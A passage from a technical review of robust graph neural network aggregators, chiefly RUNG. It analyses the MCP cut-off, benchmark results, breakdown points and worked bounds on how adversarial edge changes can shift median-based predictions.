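The cut-off $\gamma$ matters more than any other setting. A smaller $\gamma$ removes more false edges but also more genuine ones, which lowers clean accuracy. The best value depended on the attack budget. Small attacks called for a $\gamma$ large enough to keep the penalty close to the absolute penalty, and large attacks for a $\gamma$ of about 0.5. Hou and colleagues used $\gamma = 3$ throughout, for fairness. With $\gamma = 0.5$, RUNG kept more than 70% accuracy on Cora even after a global attack on half or more of the edges, but a defender would have to know the attacker's budget in advance to choose this value.

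The number of layers matters less. Accuracy improves with more layers, but three to five already give reasonable results.

Separating the MLP from the aggregation layers is important for RUNG's robustness. A version that multiplies by a learned matrix in every layer, like a GCN, scored 56.5% on Cora ML and 53.1% on Citeseer under the 40% global attack, about nine and twelve points less than the standard version. The paper's explanation is that a learned matrix can bring two dissimilar nodes closer together, so a false edge that stands out in the first layer may pass the cut-off in the second. The differences across edges correlated about four times less between layers in the GCN version than in the standard one.

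Adversarial training, in which the model trains on attacked graphs, further raised RUNG's accuracy on Cora ML, from 78.9% to 81.8% at an attack budget of 5% and from 65.1% to 69.1% at 40%.

### How unbiased is RUNG?

An estimator is unbiased in the usual statistical sense if it gives the right answer on average. Hou and colleagues do not prove that RUNG does. The description of the MCP as "nearly unbiased" comes from regression, where it means that the penalty does not shrink large coefficients. For graphs, the evidence is mainly a simulation, a measurement and the accuracies above.

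The simulation used points from a two-dimensional normal distribution around (0, 0) and outliers around (8, 8). With 15%, 30% or 45% outliers, the MCP estimate stayed near the clean mean, while the geometric median moved further away as the share of outliers grew. This case favours a cut-off because the outliers lie about eleven standard deviations from the clean centre, with almost no points in between. When more than half of the points were outliers, the MCP estimate moved to the outliers' centre.

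The measurement summed the squared shifts in each node's aggregated vector after an attack. With the absolute penalty, the total grew as the attack budget increased, while with RUNG it stayed near zero. Yet RUNG's accuracy on Cora ML falls by almost twenty points in the 40% global attack. The largest shifts dominate a sum of squares, so many small shifts across a class boundary can lower accuracy substantially while adding little to the total.

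Small shifts are what the formula would lead one to expect, because the pull disappears only beyond $\gamma$. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows what an attacker can still do inside the cut-off. Suppose a node and its $c$ genuine neighbours all have the same vector, and $m$ false neighbours lie at distance $y < \gamma$. With equal degrees and the neighbours held fixed, the node stays where it is as long as

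$$m\left(1 - \frac{y}{\gamma}\right) \le c.$$

For four genuine neighbours and $\gamma = 3$, this gives the smallest number of false neighbours that can move the node:

| Distance of the false neighbours | Absolute penalty | MCP |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 9 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 or more | 5 | no number is enough |

The MCP is hardly better than the absolute penalty against near neighbours. Real neighbours are scattered, so the node starts to move with fewer false edges than the table suggests. But a near neighbour can pull the node only a short way. To change the prediction, the attacker usually needs some false neighbours that lie across the class boundary and still within $\gamma$ of the node. RUNG therefore protects nodes far from the boundary well and nodes close to it much less.

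The attacks behaved accordingly. Against RUNG, PGD chose edges between nodes with much smaller differences than it did against the other estimators.

A false neighbour can also avoid the cut-off by having a high degree, because RUNG divides each node's vector by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the node's degree, before it measures the difference. Suppose a target has $d = 6$ and a false neighbour's vector points in the opposite direction, with both vectors of length 4. If the false neighbour has $d = 5$, the scaled difference is 3.4 and RUNG drops the edge. If it has $d = 25$, the scaled difference is only 2.4 and the edge keeps about a fifth of the maximum pull, even though the original vectors are just as far apart.

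The cut-off also makes RUNG's robustness harder to test. An edge whose endpoints are more than $\gamma$ apart has zero weight, so slightly raising its adjacency entry changes almost nothing except the degrees, and a gradient attack is unlikely to pick it. The edge might still help an attacker in combination with others, because RUNG recomputes the weights in every layer. If nearer false neighbours first draw the target towards a distant one, that neighbour can come within the cut-off. Hou and colleagues do not describe an attack that smooths the cut-off or searches for such combinations, so even their adaptive results are upper bounds on RUNG's robustness.

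### Independent tests

Ngo and colleagues included RUNG in their May 2026 benchmark, where ElasticGNN and RUNG represent robust aggregation. The benchmark's attacks on defended models were not tailored to RUNG's cut-off. In the evasion setting with one changed edge, RUNG misclassified 18.6% of the targets on both Cora and Citeseer, averaged over seven attacks. ElasticGNN misclassified 22.5% and 21.3%, which supports the ranking of the two penalties. GNNGuard misclassified the fewest, 7.4% and 3.9%, although it had almost completely failed in the adaptive retest. Its lead over RUNG reflects how the attacks chose their edges more than the relative strength of the two defences.

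On two Wikipedia graphs in which linked pages usually belong to different classes, RUNG misclassified fewer than 2% of the targets in the evasion setting, but 12% to 14% after poisoning. It may have misclassified so few in the evasion setting simply because it had dropped most of the edges. GNNGuard removed every edge on one of these graphs, and no attack changed any of its predictions there. Hou and colleagues had left such graphs and better efficiency to future work.

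RUNG is slow in practice, although in theory its computing time grows with the numbers of nodes and edges, as a GCN's does. In the benchmark, training took 131 seconds on Cora, compared with 5 for ElasticGNN and 2 for GNNGuard. On PubMed, training took 71 minutes, compared with about 4 seconds for GNNGuard, and Ngo and colleagues could not complete RUNG's evaluation within their 120-hour limit.

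## How the estimators compare and what their guarantees cover

The six designs differ mainly in what they compare a neighbour with, and this affects both their breakdown points and their costs.

| Design | Compares a neighbour with | Weight | Breakdown point | Growth of cost | Diffusion | Strongest attack faced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median and trimmed mean | The other inputs, one coordinate at a time | Zero outside the middle ranks | 1/2 (median), about α (trimmed mean) | Sorting in every coordinate | No | Transfer |
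| Soft Medoid | Every other input | Falls exponentially with total distance | 1/2 | Square of the inputs per node | Yes, in all strong results | Transfer |
| Soft Median | The element-wise median | Falls exponentially with distance | 1/2 | Linear in the inputs per node | Yes, except in PPRGo, which has its own PageRank weights | Adaptive |
| RobustGCN | Nothing, uses the sender's variance | Falls exponentially with variance | Same as the mean | Linear in the edges | No | Adaptive |
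| GNNGuard | The receiving node | Rises with cosine similarity, zero below a cut-off | Same as the mean | Linear in the edges as published, all pairs of nodes in the released code | No | Adaptive |
| RUNG | The receiving node | Falls with distance, zero beyond γ | No theorem | Linear in the nodes and edges | No, but it has ten layers | Adaptive, without smoothing the cut-off |

The breakdown points roughly agree with the results of adaptive attacks. In Hou and colleagues' local attack on Cora ML, with a budget equal to the target's degree, accuracy fell to 6.0% for RobustGCN, 14.0% for GNNGuard and 46.7% for the Soft Median. But GraphCON, a network modelled on differential equations, kept 41.3% accuracy even though it has no breakdown theorem, so a high breakdown point is not the only way to resist such an attack.

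The cost column gives little indication of actual running times. *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* lists the same linear growth for RobustGCN as for a GCN, but when Geisler and colleagues timed both on PubMed, a training epoch took 135.5 milliseconds for RobustGCN and 6.0 for the GCN. With diffusion, an epoch took 497.8 milliseconds for the Soft Medoid and 66.1 for the GCN.

### A bounded output can still change class

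An output that stays bounded can still cross a class boundary.

Suppose a node receives the clean values −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6, and is assigned to class A if the median is positive and class B if it is negative. The median is 0.2, so the prediction is A. An attacker then adds an edge to a node with the value −1, which lowers the median to −0.05 and changes the prediction to B. Only 25% of the inputs are false, and the median is still between the smallest and largest clean values, as guaranteed.

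Any false value below −0.2 changes the class, so the attacker doesn't need an outlier and could also use −0.25, which lies inside the clean range. The next table shows how several estimators respond when the edge weights are equal. The last row gives the value that minimises RUNG's penalty, the MCP, without RUNG's added pull towards the node's own starting vector.

| Estimator | Clean | Add −1 | Add −0.25 | Delete 0.6 |
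|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.17 | −0.13 | 0.06 | −0.05 |
| Median | 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.03 | −0.05 |
| Soft Medoid, T = 1 | 0.18 | −0.03 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Soft Median, T = 1 | 0.18 | −0.06 | 0.02 | −0.05 |
| MCP, γ = 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.3 or 0.2 (tie) |

When the false value is −0.25, the mean gives the correct class, but the median and the Soft Medoid do not. The Soft Median gives the correct class by a small margin, and its result drops to −0.05 if the software uses the lower of the two middle values as the reference point. The MCP is robust to the distant false value but not to the near one.

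Deleting the 0.6 shifts the median as much as adding the −1 does, but the breakdown point does not cover deletions.

For the median, the worst case follows directly from the sorted list. Adding a value at the bottom moves the middle down by half a place, and so does deleting a value from the top. With $n$ clean values and $\Delta < n$ edge changes of either kind, the attacker can push the median down at most to the clean value at rank

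$$\frac{n+1-\Delta}{2},$$

where a half rank means the average of the two values around it. In the example, $n = 3$ and $\Delta = 1$ give rank 1.5, the average of −0.3 and 0.2.

An extreme false value can move a mean much further than a deletion can, so deletions may matter more for a median than single-edge tests on a GCN suggest.

### How many false edges a node can take

A node with $d$ neighbours has $d + 1$ clean inputs, counting its self-loop. Adding $d$ false inputs makes the false share of all inputs $d/(2d+1)$, just under one half. Adding one more brings it to exactly one half.

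| Neighbours | Clean inputs | Additions that stay below half | False share at that point | Additions that reach half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 33.3% | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 40.0% | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 44.4% | 5 |
| 10 | 11 | 10 | 47.6% | 11 |

If all inputs have equal weight, the guarantee covers any budget up to 100% of the target node's degree, however the attacker splits it between additions and deletions.

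In absolute numbers, this is little protection for poorly connected nodes. A node with one neighbour reaches half after two insertions.

Nodes with more neighbours can tolerate more false edges, but the guarantee weakens near its limit. With ten neighbours and ten false edges, a single unfavourable clean input can decide the class, even if the other ten clean inputs all favour the correct one.

### How damage spreads through the second layer

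In a two-layer model, an indirect attack can cause the same kind of shift.

Suppose the target's second layer receives −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The 0.2 comes from a neighbour, which took the median of its own three inputs in the first layer, also −0.3, 0.2 and 0.6. The attacker links this neighbour to a node with the value −1, and the neighbour's median falls to −0.05. The target now takes the median of −0.3, −0.05 and 0.6, which is −0.05, and changes class.

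One false edge was enough, although all of the target's own edges are genuine. (The example leaves out the learned matrix and the non-linear function between the layers.)

A direct attack also does more damage in the second layer than the count of false edges suggests. If the attacker adds $d$ edges to a target with $d$ neighbors, the second layer receives $d$ false inputs. The false edges have also changed the target's own first-layer result, which the second layer receives through the self-loop. As a result, $d + 1$ of the $2d + 1$ inputs, just over half, no longer have their clean values. The output is still bounded, because the self-loop's value has moved only a limited distance.

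### From a number of edges to a share of weight

With diffusion, the guarantee depends on the false inputs' share of the total weight, so counting the false edges at a node is not enough. The attacker can also change the weights, because they depend on the edges.

In one example, the target's only neighbour has one other link, and the attacker connects the target to a node with very many links. Without diffusion, one of the target's three inputs is false, and the guarantee holds.

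With diffusion at $\alpha = 0.15$, a random walk from the target has a probability of $0.85 \times 1/2 = 0.425$ of crossing the false edge on its first step. It has the same probability of moving to the genuine neighbour, and from there it returns to the target with probability 0.425 and can try again. The total probability of crossing is at least

$$\frac{0.425}{1 - 0.425^2} \approx 0.52.$$

Few of these walks return, because the node on the other side has many links. A single false edge can therefore put about half of the PageRank weight on the attacker's side, whereas without diffusion the attacker needs two false edges to reach half of the inputs. The method then keeps only the largest weights, which may reduce this share, since a well-connected node spreads its weight over many others.

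An attacker can also make the target give weight to false inputs without changing any of the target's own edges. Suppose the target has four neighbours and the attacker adds an edge to one of them, which then has four edges in total. About 4.5% of the walks, $(0.85/4)^2$, cross the false edge on their second step.

Diffusion still helps in practice, but the guarantee now depends on how much weight an attacker can redirect with a given number of edge changes. The breakdown theorems do not cover this.

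### What a guarantee on the prediction would need

To guarantee a prediction, one must first set an explicit bound on how far the allowed edge changes can move one aggregation. One must then propagate this bound through the remaining layers and compare the result with the classification margin, which is the predicted class's lead over the runner-up.

A network with two median layers shows how this would work. Let $b_1$ be the largest shift that the edge changes can cause in any coordinate of the first layer's output. Let $b_2$ be the largest shift that false or missing inputs can cause in the second layer if the other inputs keep their clean values. The second layer multiplies its inputs by a learned matrix $W$ before taking the median. If $L$ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of $W$, the class scores move by at most

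$$b_2 + L\,b_1.$$

This holds because a median shifts by no more than the largest shift among its inputs, and the usual activation functions do not enlarge a shift. One class's score could fall by $b_2 + L b_1$ while another's rises by the same amount, so the prediction does not change if the margin is larger than $2(b_2 + L b_1)$.

The factor $L$ can be large. With 64 hidden coordinates and weights of about 0.1 in absolute value, it is 6.4. A first-layer shift of 0.05 then counts as 0.32 in the second layer, and the margin would have to exceed 0.64 to cover this term alone.

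Geisler and colleagues describe the Soft Medoid's finite maxbias as a robustness guarantee for the node vectors in each layer, but they do not connect it to the margin. The temperature $T$ makes that connection harder to calculate, because lowering it reduces the influence of distant false inputs but makes the output change more abruptly when the inputs shift slightly. Damage from the first layer may therefore grow in the second.

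*Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* calls the breakdown point a well-established indicator that "does not prove adversarial robustness". It also warns that the Soft Median, like most defences, can give a false sense of security.

RUNG does allow an explicit bound through all its layers. The following calculation is not in the paper by Hou and colleagues. In RUNG's update, an edge's weight times the difference across it is at most 1/2, however far away the neighbour is. The update can therefore be written as

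$$f_i^{(k+1)} = \frac{q\,f_i^{(k)} + \lambda f_i^{(0)} + e}{q+\lambda}, \qquad \lVert e\rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{2},$$

where $q = \sum_j w_{ij}/d_i$ and $d_i$ is the node's degree after the attack. The layers start at $f_i^{(0)}$, the vector that the MLP computes from the node's own features. If one layer's output is within $\sqrt{d_i}/(2\lambda)$ of this vector, the formula keeps the next one within the same distance. Hence

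$$\left\lVert f_i^{(k)} - f_i^{(0)}\right\rVert \le \frac{\sqrt{d_i}}{2\lambda}$$

in every layer, whatever edges the attacker changes anywhere in the graph.

For a node with four genuine neighbours and one false one, and $\lambda = 0.25$, the limit is 4.5. The lead of one class over another can change by at most $\sqrt 2$ times this distance, or 6.3. The prediction is safe if the MLP alone gives the predicted class a lead of more than 6.3.

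This guarantee is valid but not very useful, because it covers only nodes that the model would classify the same way without the graph. It is also too loose to explain RUNG's good results, since the same limit applies to the version with the absolute penalty, which is much less robust.

Randomized smoothing guarantees predictions, but only those of the smoothed classifier. For correctly classified nodes on Cora ML, Geisler and colleagues report an average certified radius of 0.89 added edges, out of a maximum of one, for the Soft Medoid with diffusion at $T = 0.2$, compared with 0.25 for a GCN. The breakdown theorem covers four added edges at a node with four neighbours, but it doesn't guarantee that the node's prediction stays the same.

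### The breakdown point as a proxy

Geisler and colleagues defend the breakdown point as a worst-case proxy. They argue that an attacker who wants a large effect will probably choose neighbours with very different features, and that robust estimators typically have a lower error for bounded changes as well. They add that the bias cannot be very high if the false inputs are close to the clean ones.

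A simple case shows when this argument works. Suppose a node has many clean inputs that follow a normal distribution, and a share $\epsilon$ of all its inputs is false and lies on one side. The median then moves at most to the point that has a share

$$\frac{\tfrac12 - \epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$$

of the clean distribution on the attacker's side. This gives the maxbias curve of the median, while the mean moves by $\epsilon$ times the distance of the false inputs from the clean centre. In the next table, all distances are in standard deviations of the clean inputs.

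| False share | Largest shift of the median | Distance at which the mean shifts as much |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.14 | 1.4 |
| 25% | 0.43 | 1.7 |
| 33.3% | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| 44.4% | 1.28 | 2.9 |

When 25% of the inputs are false, the median is safer than the mean if the false inputs lie more than 1.7 standard deviations from the clean centre. Between 0.43 and 1.7 standard deviations, the median moves further than the mean. The upper limit of this range rises with the share of false inputs, reaching 2.9 standard deviations when 44.4% are false.

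The defenders' argument is therefore sound when classes are far apart relative to the spread within each class. In the running example, the false value of −6 is about 50 standard deviations from the clean mean, and the median is clearly better. When classes overlap or a node's neighbours disagree, the median's advantage can disappear. Even a shift of 0.43 standard deviations changes the prediction if the clean centre is closer than that to the boundary.

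Chen and colleagues found that the Jaccard method was generally the best of their baselines against direct attacks, which they take as confirmation that the false neighbours are outliers. This is some evidence that false neighbours are distant, but Nettack chose these ones to fool a linearised GCN, and an attacker who targets a median does not need distant neighbours.
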